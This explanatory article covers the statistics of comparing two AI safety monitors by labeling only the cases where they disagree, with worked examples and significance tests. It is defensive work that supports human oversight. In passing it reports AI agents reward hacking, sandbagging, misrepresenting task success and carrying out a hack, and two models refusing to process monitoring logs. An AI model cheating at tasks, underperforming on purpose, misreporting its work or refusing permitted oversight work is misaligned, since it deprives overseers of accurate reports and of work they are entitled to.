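# Comparing two AI safety monitors by labeling only the cases where they disagree

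## Two monitors, the same cases and a limited number of human labels

An AI safety monitor runs alongside an AI model and flags inputs or outputs that look harmful. The operator of a chatbot might use one to stop requests for help with a cyberattack. A company whose AI agents write code might use one to catch an agent that cheats on its task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats the monitor as the second of two layers of defense, behind the model's own safety training, which is brittle. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that AI developers use internally.

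A monitor takes one case at a time, which may be a prompt, a reply, or the full transcript of an agent's work, and either flags it or clears it. Most monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold that the operator can change. Pramod and colleagues tie the choice of threshold to the number of false alarms that human reviewers have time to check. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. The same model at two thresholds therefore amounts to two monitors, and any comparison has to fix the thresholds first.

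Monitors are built in several ways and vary widely in price. One kind, the guard model, is a language model trained to classify text for safety. A recent example is Astroware AI's HaloGuard 1.0, which comes in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. It receives a user's prompt before the main model does, and returns a verdict and the category of the written policy that the prompt falls under. The developers report in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) that the smaller version wrongly flags 4.3% of safe prompts and lets through 9.5% of harmful ones, on average over seven public benchmarks.

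A probe is a small classifier that uses the monitored model's internal computations instead of running a language model of its own. While the monitored model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long vector of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one), and the probe takes those vectors as input. The simplest kind learns a single weight vector w. Its score is the average of w·x over the vectors x that a chosen layer produces for the prompt's tokens, and it flags the prompt if the score passes the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes for cyberattack requests, which informed the probes the company now runs in Gemini. On very long prompts, the plain average missed 99% of attacks, presumably because a few harmful sentences barely change an average over hundreds of thousands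 of harmless tokens. A probe that takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%. Since the monitored model produces the vectors anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language-model classifier, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of probes for malicious inputs, cites a figure nearer a millionth of the compute.

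The most expensive kind of monitor is the transcript monitor, usually a general-purpose language model instructed to read the record of an agent's run and decide whether the agent misbehaved. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and several other models as transcript monitors. They used transcripts that METR (2025), an organization that evaluates frontier AI, had labeled for reward hacking (cheating at a task) and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). With thresholds set to flag 5% of the benign transcripts, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to process the logs.

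### Why teams compare monitors, and what they run short of

Teams replace monitors about as often as they replace other machine-learning systems. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) lists the usual occasions: retraining on fresh data, fine-tuning, storing the weights at lower precision, distilling a large model into a small one, or a vendor replacing the model behind an interface without notice. Each time, the team has an old system and a new one that may be worse.

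Money is often the reason for comparing two monitors. Guard models come in several sizes, and a smaller one is a tempting substitute for a larger one. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, one of the models in the benchmark *TRACE* (2026), has versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a cheaper successor to Anthropic's existing classifiers. Anthropic ran the successor in shadow on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025, so it scored the traffic without acting on it. A probe scored everything and passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The system needed roughly a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that put every exchange through a language model, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

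Measuring a flag rate like that takes no human labor, but it doesn't show whether a monitor flags less because it raises fewer false alarms or because it misses more harmful cases. A monitor can also do better than another on one kind of error and worse on the other. In the results of Kramár and colleagues, the probe they selected for further tests wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate cybersecurity questions, compared with 14.1% for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt. But on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. A team that wants to swap one for the other therefore needs to know both error rates on its own traffic, which requires someone to establish which cases really were harmful.

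People usually do the labeling, and they are slow. METR had already begun to rely on language-model monitors when it noted that it had no ground truth to check them against. It then built a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts, of which staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 by hand. The other 8,229 are labeled "presumed benign", and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, or about 490 transcripts.

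Human labeling is difficult partly because transcripts can be very long. Hall and Thompson recount METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 hack by AI agents that left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had other AI agents do much of the reading, which cost around $400,000, and warned that those agents may have made errors that nobody caught. Labeling can also require expertise. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) name the lack of reliably annotated data as the key difficulty in measuring monitors. For one category in their benchmark, where a model games the specification of its task, two domain experts reviewed each response, and a label was accepted only if both agreed.

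Getting verdicts from the monitors takes very little effort compared with getting human labels, so a team can run both monitors on every case it has and record their verdicts. With a limited number of human labels, it can check those verdicts on only some of the cases.

### Error rates and the table of verdicts

Every case has a true status, harmful or benign, under a written policy. Adjudication is the human decision on that status. People get some of these decisions wrong, but for now the adjudicated status counts as the truth.

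For a single monitor there are then four outcomes. Harmful cases divide into those that it flags (true positives, TP) and those that it clears (false negatives, FN, or misses). Benign cases divide into those that it flags (false positives, FP, or false alarms) and those that it clears (true negatives, TN). The two error rates are

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

FNR = FN / (FN + TP)

The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it clears. Yang and colleagues call these rates the False Alarm Rate and the Miss Rate. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful.

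The denominators are easy to get wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are harmful, a prevalence of 1%, and a monitor flags 80 of the harmful cases and 198 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its FNR is 20% and its FPR is 2%, but 198 of its 278 flags, or 71%, are false alarms. A reviewer who checks the flags sees the 71% but can't directly observe either error rate, because they never see the cases the monitor cleared. The gap between the 2% and the 71% is due to low prevalence, and prevalence in real traffic tends to be low. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions.

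Without any labels, the team can see how often each combination of verdicts from the two monitors, A and B, occurs. In the notation below, the first digit is A's verdict and the second is B's, with 1 for a flag and 0 for a clear.

| | B flags | B clears |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | n11 (agreed-flagged) | n10 (A-only) |
| **A clears** | n01 (B-only) | n00 (agreed-clear) |

The A-only and B-only cases are the disagreements. The four counts add up to N, the number of cases.

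True status cuts each cell in two. Write h11, h10, h01 and h00 for the number of harmful cases in each cell; the rest of the cell, n11 − h11 and so on, is benign. That makes eight groups. Two of them contain errors that A and B have in common: the h00 harmful cases that both monitors clear are shared misses, and the n11 − h11 benign cases that both flag are shared false alarms. If H is the total number of harmful cases,

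H = h11 + h10 + h01 + h00,

then prevalence is H/N, and the definitions above turn into

FNR of A = (h01 + h00) / H

FNR of B = (h10 + h00) / H

FPR of A = [(n11 − h11) + (n10 − h10)] / (N − H)

FPR of B = [(n11 − h11) + (n01 − h01)] / (N − H)

Monitors A and B each missed the harmful cases that only the other caught, plus those that neither caught.

### A running example

Suppose a team uses A and is thinking of replacing it with B, which is cheaper. The team runs both on 100,000 agent transcripts. Both monitors flag the same 300, A alone flags 500, B alone flags 200, and neither flags the other 99,000. In total, A flags 800 transcripts and B flags 500.

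The team's reviewers label all 700 disagreements and no other cases. They find that 60 of the 500 A-only cases and 30 of the 200 B-only cases are harmful.

| Verdicts | Cases | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | n11 = 300 | h11 = ? | 300 − h11 |
| A only | n10 = 500 | h10 = 60 | 440 |
| B only | n01 = 200 | h01 = 30 | 170 |
| Neither flags | n00 = 99,000 | h00 = ? | 99,000 − h00 |

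Stopping there is appealing because it saves so much reading. The reviewers have read 700 transcripts, while a full evaluation would have required them to read 100,000. At half an hour each (a guess, and probably too low for long agent runs), that is 350 hours of work instead of 50,000, or about two months of one person's time instead of twenty-five years.

There is also a logical reason to label only the disagreements. A case is either harmful or benign, so when two monitors give it the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong. Either way, the case doesn't favor one monitor over the other. Balachandran bases a method on this. If the loss for each verdict depends only on the verdict and the case's true status, for instance 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, then both monitors have the same loss on an agreed case, whatever its label. The entire difference in their average loss therefore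 comes from the disagreements. Balachandran concludes that labels on agreed cases are wasted, and under realistic updates the old and new models agree on 80% to 99.9% of traffic. In the running example they agree on 99.3%.

Labeling only the cases where two models disagree is a practice that predates AI safety monitors. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, compared a baseline diagnostic model with an updated one by adjudicating only 307 of 4,302 episodes, which cut the number of labels by 93%. Their method also takes an assumed prevalence as an input.

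The team in the example wants to compare the monitors' error rates, not their average losses. It wants to know whether B would miss more than A does, whether B would raise more false alarms, and by how much. The denominator of an average loss is N, which the team knows. The denominators of the FNR and FPR are H and N − H, and the team doesn't know H. It equals 90 + h11 + h00, where h11 could in principle be anything from 0 to 300 and h00 anything from 0 to 99,000. In *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) pose the general question, "What can disagreement labels decide?" This team needs to know which statements about the FPR and FNR of A and B follow from the 700 labels, with h11 and h00 still unknown.

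## Derivations: what labels on the disagreements determine

After the 700 disagreements are labeled, the only unknowns are h11, the number of harmful cases that both monitors flagged, and h00, the number that both cleared. Any combination of values within their ranges is possible. The disagreement labels determine a quantity if it has the same value for every combination. Finding two combinations that give different values proves that they don't.

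### Differences in counts and in cost

Monitor A catches h11 + h10 harmful cases and B catches h11 + h01. The unknown h11 is in both totals, so it drops out of the difference:

extra catches of A = (h11 + h10) − (h11 + h01) = h10 − h01 = 60 − 30 = 30

The shared false alarms drop out in the same way:

extra false alarms of A = (n10 − h10) − (n01 − h01) = 440 − 170 = 270

A therefore catches 30 more harmful transcripts than B and raises 270 more false alarms, whatever the 99,300 unread transcripts contain. B is right on 470 of the disagreements (the 440 benign transcripts that only A flagged and the 30 harmful ones that only B flagged), and A is right on the other 230. They are right equally often where they agree, so B makes 240 fewer errors over all 100,000 transcripts.

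A team that ranked monitors by accuracy would switch to B on that basis. But accuracy treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, and few safety teams would accept that. Let a miss cost c and a false alarm cost f. Then

cost of A − cost of B = 270f − 30c

and A is the better choice if a miss costs more than nine false alarms. If a false alarm takes up half an hour of a reviewer's time, A pays for itself when catching one more harmful transcript is worth more than four and a half hours of review. B is also cheaper to run, and the team can add that saving to A's side of the comparison without labeling anything.

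Errors don't all have to count equally. Missing an agent that deletes a customer's database is presumably worse than missing one that exaggerates its progress. As long as an error's weight depends on the case and the verdict, and not on which monitor gave the verdict, cases where the monitors agree still add equal amounts to both totals. The team then only has to judge the severity of the 700 disagreements.

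Medical researchers use the same trade-off to compare screening tests. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, express it as the ratio of extra false positives to extra true positives, which is 270/30 = 9 here. They warn that the ratio depends on prevalence and applies only to the sampled population, because extra catches grow with the number of harmful cases while extra false alarms grow with the number of benign ones. If harmful transcripts became three times as common and both monitors kept their error rates, A would make about 90 extra catches for nearly the same 270 extra false alarms, or about three false alarms per extra catch. A's trade-off will therefore look better on transcripts from accounts already under suspicion than it is on ordinary traffic.

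These counts are exact for the 100,000 transcripts in the batch. Judging whether a difference of 30 would recur in next month's traffic requires a significance test.

### Differences in rates

Dividing these counts by H and N − H gives the differences in rates:

FNR of B − FNR of A = 30 / H

FPR of A − FPR of B = 270 / (N − H)

Both denominators are positive, so each difference in rates has the same sign as its numerator. B has the higher false-negative rate and A has the higher false-positive rate, whatever H is.

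The labels on the disagreements are enough to establish that B's FNR is higher than A's for every possible combination of h11 and h00, because the same unseen labels enter both rates. Working out each monitor's range separately obscures this. A's FNR could be anything from 7.7% (if h11 = 300 and h00 = 0) to 99.9% (if h11 = 0 and h00 = 99,000), and B's could be anything from 15.4% to nearly 100%, so the ranges overlap almost completely. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) analyzes the general mistake of comparing separate ranges. Subtracting one interval from the other combines incompatible values of the same label, as if a transcript could be harmful when A judges it and benign when B does.

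The labels do not determine the sizes of the two differences. The reviewers have found 90 harmful cases, so H is at least 90, but the labels put no useful upper limit on it.

| Harmful cases (H) | FNR difference | FPR difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 33.3 points | 0.270 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 0.273 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.300 points |

A gap of 33 points would probably rule B out, while many teams could accept 3 points in return for a cheaper monitor and fewer false alarms. The disagreement labels are compatible with either gap, but the FPR difference barely depends on H. When harm is rare, almost all cases are benign, so N − H is close to N, which the team knows. Going from 90 harmful cases to 1,000 multiplies H by about eleven but shrinks N − H by less than 1%. Unfortunately, this means the labels give a precise difference in false alarms but not in missed harm, which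 is usually the more serious error for a safety monitor.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags and the share of benign cases that it clears, so the two groups get equal weight. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues show that the disagreement labels and H together determine the difference in balanced accuracy between two monitors. In the running example, A's balanced accuracy minus B's is half of 30/H − 270/(N − H). This is positive when H is below 10,000, or 10% of the transcripts, even though B has higher plain accuracy at any prevalence. A team that is confident that prevalence is well under 10% doesn't need a more precise estimate to know that A has the higher balanced accuracy.

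Knowing H exactly would determine both differences in rates but not the rates themselves. If H were 600, B's FNR would be exactly 5 points above A's, but A's FNR could still be anywhere between 40% and 90%, depending on how many of the other 510 harmful cases both monitors missed.

One way to get from differences to levels without labeling agreed cases is to assume that the old monitor's rates are known. This is the approach of *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*. Write TPR for the true-positive rate, the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, which equals one minus the FNR. The method then amounts to

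TPR of new = TPR of old + (extra catches of new) / H

with a matching formula for benign cases. Musgrove and colleagues took the old model's rates from an earlier validation, in which it had flagged 98.8% of true heart-rhythm episodes and cleared 72.7% of false ones. They assumed that the new batch of 4,302 held 2,645 true episodes and 1,657 false ones, and calculated that the updated model cleared 87.5% of the false ones.

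Any error in the old model's assumed rate carries directly into the new model's estimate. The assumed rates can be partly checked without labels, because together with the assumed prevalence they imply how many cases the old model should flag. In this batch, they imply 0.988 × 2,645 + 0.273 × 1,657, or about 3,066 episodes, but the old model flagged 2,912. This gap is far too large to be chance, so at least one of the three assumed numbers was wrong for the new data. An AI company can do the same calculation before reusing a monitor's error rates from last quarter.

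### Ratios of rates

It is tempting to skip the denominators altogether and take a ratio. B missed 60 harmful transcripts that A caught, and A missed 30 that B caught, so B seems to miss twice as many. That would be right if the monitors had no misses in common. In general,

FNR of B / FNR of A = (h10 + h00) / (h01 + h00) = (60 + h00) / (30 + h00)

H cancels in this ratio, but h00, the number of shared misses, doesn't. With 20 shared misses the ratio is 80/50 = 1.6, and with 270 it is 330/300 = 1.1. Adding the same positive number to the top and bottom of a fraction moves it toward 1, so the ratio can't exceed 60/30 = 2, its value with no shared misses. The labels on the disagreements therefore show that B misses more cases than A, but at most twice as many.

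The same happens with false alarms. The disagreements alone give an FPR ratio of 440/170, or about 2.6, for A compared with B. If the monitors also share 60 false alarms, the true ratio is 500/230, or about 2.2. A ratio computed only from disagreements therefore exaggerates the difference between two monitors, most of all when they make mostly the same errors. For example, two guard models trained on the same data could disagree on only a handful of cases, and one could make twice as many errors as the other on those cases, while their overall error rates are almost identical.

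### What further labels add

Suppose the reviewers then read the 300 transcripts that both monitors flagged, which takes another 150 hours at half an hour each, and find 240 harmful and 60 benign. They have now labeled all 1,000 transcripts that either monitor flagged.

| | A | B | A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases flagged | 300 | 270 | 1.11 |
| Benign cases flagged | 500 | 230 | 2.17 |
| Share of flags that are harmful | 37.5% | 54% | 0.69 |

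The TPR of A is 300/H and that of B is 270/H, where H is the unknown number of harmful transcripts. H cancels from the ratio, so the relative TPR is 300/270, or about 1.11, and B catches 10% fewer harmful transcripts than A. Similarly, N − H cancels from the ratio of the FPRs, so the relative FPR is 500/230.

Medical researchers worked this out long ago because confirming cancer takes a biopsy, and doctors can't ethically perform one on somebody whose screening tests were all negative. Pepe and Alonzo (2001) compare this to a case-control study, which can estimate a relative risk but not an absolute one. They develop a regression method for finding which factors change the relative rates, and use it to examine, for example, whether the comparison between two prostate cancer tests differs by patients' race. *Comparison of the accuracy of two tests with a confirmatory procedure* (1997) identifies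 the same two ratios as the useful measures and treats the comparison as a matched study in which each person is their own match.

The ratios can still be estimated if each case goes through only one of the tests. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) credits this result to Schatzkin and colleagues. If a trial assigns half its participants to each test, the ratio of confirmed cases in the two halves estimates the relative TPR, provided the disease is equally common in both. Van de Ven and colleagues worry about trials in which people drop out because one test is more unpleasant, since those who drop out may have a higher risk of disease. An AI company would face a similar problem if it moved its most trusted customers to monitor B first and left everybody else on A. Running both monitors on every transcript avoids this, because H is then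 the same for both.

If fewer than 5% of the transcripts are harmful, 1,000 labels are enough to place A's FPR between 0.50% and 0.53% and B's between 0.23% and 0.24%. The reviewers have now found 330 harmful cases, so A's TPR is at most 300/330, or 91%, and B's is at most 82%. The upper limit on the gap between their FNRs falls from 33 points to 9. The team still can't set a useful lower limit on either TPR without knowing h00.

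| | h00 = 20 | h00 = 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases (H) | 350 | 600 |
| TPR of A | 86% | 50% |
| TPR of B | 77% | 45% |
| FNR of B − FNR of A | 8.6 points | 5 points |
| FNR of B / FNR of A | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| TPR of A / TPR of B | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The relative TPR is 1.11 in both columns. With 20 shared misses, one monitor is fairly good and the other is noticeably worse. But with 270, both monitors miss about half of the harm, and the team should look for a third monitor instead of choosing between these two.

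Assuming that almost all cases cleared by both monitors are benign is safe only if the rate of harmful cases among them is small compared with the prevalence. Medical studies sometimes make a similar assumption. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* reports on a study that gave women three tests and confirmed the diagnosis only after at least one positive result. Its statistical analysis assumed that women negative on all three had a nearly zero probability of disease, and reported absolute rates on that basis. The researchers had planned for more than 25,500 women and a prevalence of 0.8%, or about 200 cases of disease. If one in a thousand of the women who tested negative had the disease, that could add up to 25 cases to the 200. In the running example, 270 of the 99,000 transcripts cleared by both monitors are harmful. That is a rate of only 0.27%,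 but including them lowers A's TPR from 91% to 50%.

A team can distinguish the two columns only by labeling cases that both monitors cleared. Reading all 99,000 is impractical, so the team would have to estimate h00 from a random sample.

### Rankings that agreed cases can change

Cases where the monitors agree cancel when we compare counts or weighted error totals, because each case adds the same amount to both monitors' totals. They don't always cancel under several other popular ways of ranking classifiers, so labels on the disagreements may not be enough to determine even which monitor ranks higher.

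The F1 score is probably the most common of these. It rewards a monitor for catching harm and penalizes it for flagging too much:

F1 = 2 × (harmful cases flagged) / (H + all cases flagged)

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues give an example with ten cases. Two classifiers disagree on three of them, and only one of those three is positive (harmful, in the terms of a safety monitor). The first classifier flags all three and the second flags none. Both flag three of the other cases and clear the remaining four. Suppose the team even knows that exactly four of the ten cases are harmful, which leaves three harmful cases among those where the classifiers agree. If both classifiers cleared those three, the first scores higher, with an F1 of 1/5 against 0. If both flagged them, the second scores higher, with 6/7 against 4/5.

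The paper also derives a rule for when this can happen. A has the higher F1 if its harmful flags times (H + B's flags) exceed B's harmful flags times (H + A's flags). In the running example, A flags 800 transcripts and B flags 500, so the condition is

(60 + h11)(H + 500) > (30 + h11)(H + 800)

Substituting H = 90 + h11 + h00 and collecting terms turns this into S > 0, where

S = 8,700 + 30·h00 − 270·h11

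A has 30 extra catches and 270 extra false alarms. B flags fewer cases, so its denominator is smaller. Each shared catch therefore raises B's score more than A's. Each shared miss adds one to both denominators, which lowers B's score more than A's.

If h11 = 0, S is positive and A wins. If h11 = 300 and h00 = 0, S is −72,300 and B wins. So the 700 labels don't determine the F1 ranking. Once the reviewers find that h11 is 240, S becomes 30·h00 − 56,100, and B wins unless the monitors share more than 1,870 misses. A rough upper limit on h00 would then settle the ranking if it were below 1,870, though the F1 scores would stay uncertain. How often F1 rankings remain open in real data is an empirical question, but they can only be open when one monitor does better on misses and the other on false alarms, because a monitor that does better on both always has the higher F1.

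The team could avoid this problem by adjusting the thresholds so that both monitors flag the same number of cases. The monitor with more catches must then have correspondingly fewer false alarms, so it is better on both kinds of error, and the disagreement labels alone determine the F1 ranking. For example, the team could lower B's threshold until B also flags 800 transcripts. It would then learn which monitor catches more when each flags 800, which may well be more useful to know if reviewers have time for 800. It would not learn whether to adopt B at its original threshold.

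Agreed cases also matter when a team uses the monitors' scores and not just their verdicts, for instance to accept a monitor's most confident verdicts and send the rest to human reviewers. Kuboyama studies a measure of this called AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. The curve shows the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong as the team accepts verdicts one at a time, most confident first. The area is smaller, and therefore better, if the errors come late. In a batch of n cases, an error on the kth accepted case adds (n − k + ½)/n² to the area.

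Kuboyama's smallest example has two cases, one of them harmful. Both monitors clear both cases, so there are no disagreements to label and accuracy is tied. But A is more confident about the first case and B about the second. If the first case is harmful, A's error is on the case it ranks first, which gives it an AUGRC of 0.375. B ranks that case second and gets 0.125, so B wins with the lower score. If the second case is harmful, the scores are reversed and A wins. In general, an agreed case contributes to the difference in scores by its error multiplied by the difference between the weights the two monitors give it. For accuracy the weights are always equal, so the case cancels, but for AUGRC they are equal only if both monitors rank the case in the same place.

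This can require a great many labels. Suppose two monitors clear all n cases and rank them by confidence in the same order, except that A ranks B's most confident case last. Suppose also that all the cases are benign and the team gives ties to A. The team knows without any labels that accuracy is tied, but to be certain which monitor wins on AUGRC, it has to label n − 1 cases, because a single harmful case among those would make B the winner. That is a worst case, but the problem also arises on ordinary datasets. In 108 comparisons on nine of them, Kuboyama found that labels on the disagreements always settled the choice by accuracy and never settled the choice by AUGRC.

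A team may also care how a monitor does on the kind of traffic it handles worst. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, point out that the usual argument for labeling disagreements does not hold in this case. A team might have 1,000 transcripts from coding agents and 1,000 from customer-service agents, with 100 disagreements in each group.

| | Errors of A | Errors of B |
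|---|---|---|
| Coding, disagreements | 60 | 40 |
| Customer service, disagreements | 30 | 70 |

If the monitors share no errors, A's worst group is coding, with an error rate of 6%, and B's is customer service, with 7%, so A is better by this standard. If they also share 100 errors on coding transcripts and none on customer service, coding is the worst group for both, with 160 errors for A and 140 for B, so B is better. The disagreement labels determine the difference between the monitors within each group, but which group is worst for each monitor also depends on the errors they share.

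Rittler and Chaudhuri also offer a remedy. Where the classifiers agree, they have the same error rate, so one estimate per group works for all of them. The team in this example would label a random sample of agreed transcripts from each group once and add the resulting error rate to both monitors' totals. Estimating this rate is statistically no harder than estimating how often a biased coin comes up heads.

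### The labels that each claim needs

| Claim | Labels needed | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Which monitor catches more harm, and by how many cases | Disagreements | A, by 30 |
| Which raises more false alarms, and by how many | Disagreements | A, by 270 |
| Which is right more often | Disagreements | B, by 240 cases |
| Which costs less, given the cost of each error | Disagreements | A, if a miss costs more than nine false alarms |
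| Which has the higher FNR, and which the higher FPR | Disagreements | B has the higher FNR, A the higher FPR |
| Size of the FPR difference | Disagreements, and a rough upper limit on H | About 0.27 points |
| Size of the FNR difference | Disagreements, and the value of H | 30/H |
| Share of each monitor's flags that are harmful | Disagreements and agreed-flagged | 37.5% for A, 54% for B |
| Relative TPR and relative FPR | Disagreements and agreed-flagged | 1.11 and 2.17 (A compared with B) |
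| FPR of each monitor | Disagreements and agreed-flagged, and a rough upper limit on H | About 0.5% for A, 0.23% for B |
| FNR ratio | Disagreements and agreed-clear | Between 1 and 2 (B compared with A); 1.6 if h00 = 20 |
| FNR and TPR of each monitor | All four cells | TPR 86% and 77% if h00 = 20; 50% and 45% if h00 = 270 |
| F1 ranking | In general all four cells, sometimes fewer | B, unless h00 is above 1,870 |
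| Ranking by AUGRC | Usually many agreed cases as well | Depends on the monitors' scores |
| Ranking by worst-group error | Disagreements, and usually a sample of agreed cases from each group | Depends on how errors divide among groups |

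## Statistical tests on the labeled disagreements

A's lead of 30 catches is exact for this batch, but another batch from the same traffic might give a gap of 45 or 10, or even put B ahead. When two monitors have the same error rates, chance will usually put one of them ahead. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

### McNemar's test

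The textbook formula for comparing two proportions assumes that they come from separate samples. But the two monitors classify the same transcripts, and their errors are often positively correlated. *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) gives a test for this situation, which is still the usual one for comparing two classifiers on one dataset.

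For the harmful cases, the null hypothesis is that A and B have the same FNR over all the traffic that the batch came from. Shared misses add the same amount to both rates, so the rates are equal exactly when harmful cases caught only by A are as common as those caught only by B. Each harmful disagreement is then like a fair coin toss, with heads if A caught the case and tails if B did. The test ignores cases where the monitors agree because the null hypothesis doesn't restrict how many there are.

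If there are n = h10 + h01 harmful disagreements and the coin is fair, h10 has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. Its distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is

z = (h10 − h01) / √(h10 + h01)

and the square of this is McNemar's statistic:

χ² = (h10 − h01)² / (h10 + h01)

Under the null hypothesis that the two monitors are equally good, McNemar's statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. If one monitor is right in 60 of the disagreements and the other in 30, the statistic is (60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10.0. Two equally good monitors would give a split at least this uneven in about one of every 600 batches (p = 0.0016).

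The evidence for a difference comes from how the disagreements split, not how many there are. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to check whether compressed versions of a language model answer benchmark questions worse than the original. One compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B differed from the original on 8.7% of questions, with almost as many changing from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Another differed on 9.0%, but its accuracy fell by 0.79 points, and p was about 0.00002. Even running the original model twice changed 1.3% of the results.

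Kübler and colleagues also show that a gap of a given size is harder to detect when there are more disagreements. A gap of 30 gives χ² = 10 among 90 harmful disagreements but χ² = 1 among 900.

The chi-square distribution is an approximation. The exact form of the test uses the binomial distribution directly, adding up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one:

exact p = 2 × Σ C(n, x) / 2ⁿ, for x from 0 to the smaller of h10 and h01

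Because the counts are whole numbers, this tends to make p too large. The mid-p form corrects for that by subtracting the probability of the observed split, C(n, h10) / 2ⁿ. The three forms hardly differ with 90 disagreements, but they can lead to different conclusions with only a handful. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had it only afterwards and one had it only before.

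| Form of the test | p for 60 against 30 | p for 7 against 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.0016 | 0.034 |
| Exact | 0.0021 | 0.070 |
| Mid-p | 0.0015 | 0.039 |

Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each form of McNemar's test rejects a true null hypothesis at a nominal 5% level, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact form's rejection rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses some real differences that a less conservative test would detect. The chi-square form's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p form's rate stayed below 5% in all of them, and it detected differences almost as well as the chi-square form, so it is probably the best default.

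### One test for misses and one for false alarms

The same reasoning applies to the benign disagreements, where the null hypothesis is that the monitors have the same FPR. A alone flagged 440 benign transcripts and B alone flagged 170, so χ² = 270²/610 ≈ 119.5. The batch therefore gives strong evidence both that B misses more and that A raises more false alarms.

Most comparisons of classifiers run only one test, on whether each verdict was correct. A was right on 230 of the disagreements and B on 470, which gives χ² = 240²/700, or about 82. This is a valid test of whether the monitors have equal accuracy, and it overwhelmingly favors B. But it doesn't show that B misses more harm, because 610 of the 700 disagreements are benign and false alarms therefore dominate the total. Suzuki (2006), in *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, makes the same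 point about medicine. At low prevalence, accuracy barely depends on sensitivity (the medical term for the TPR), and a test with no diagnostic ability can have the higher accuracy.

The pooled test can also show no difference when the monitors differ substantially. If 200 benign transcripts had been flagged only by A, instead of 440, each monitor would have been right on 230 disagreements and the pooled χ² would be zero, even though B would still miss significantly more harmful transcripts than A.

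*Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using H2OML*, a tutorial for the statistics program Stata, uses a typical pooled test to compare two models that predict which employees will quit. Gradient boosting correctly classifies 22 people that a random forest gets wrong, and the forest correctly classifies 17 that boosting gets wrong, which gives p = 0.42. The tutorial's table also allows separate tests for people who quit and people who stayed. Among those who quit, the forest alone is correct in 8 cases and boosting alone in 5. Among those who stayed, boosting alone is correct in 17 cases and the forest alone in 9. Neither difference is significant, but they favor different models, which the pooled counts don't show.

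Medical researchers usually test sensitivity and specificity (one minus the FPR) separately, according to *Compbdt*, which describes a program for comparing diagnostic tests. Running two tests raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. A team that wants to keep that overall chance at 5% can require p below 0.025 on each test. Both splits in the running example easily meet this threshold.

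### Intervals for the size of the difference

The team needs confidence intervals to show the size of the difference, because a p-value doesn't give it. The interval for a ratio describes a different quantity from the interval for a count.

The ratio h10/h01 is 60/30 = 2. Suzuki gives the variance of the logarithm of such a ratio as 1/h10 + 1/h01, which is 0.05 here. The 95% interval is therefore

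2 × exp(±1.96 × √0.05), or 1.3 to 3.1

This interval describes only the harmful transcripts on which the monitors disagree. For each one that B alone catches, A alone catches between 1.3 and 3.1 in the long run. The interval does not apply to the ratio of the FNRs, because transcripts that both monitors miss bring that ratio closer to 1. B's FNR is still unlikely to be more than 3.1 times A's, but it could be less than 1.3 times A's.

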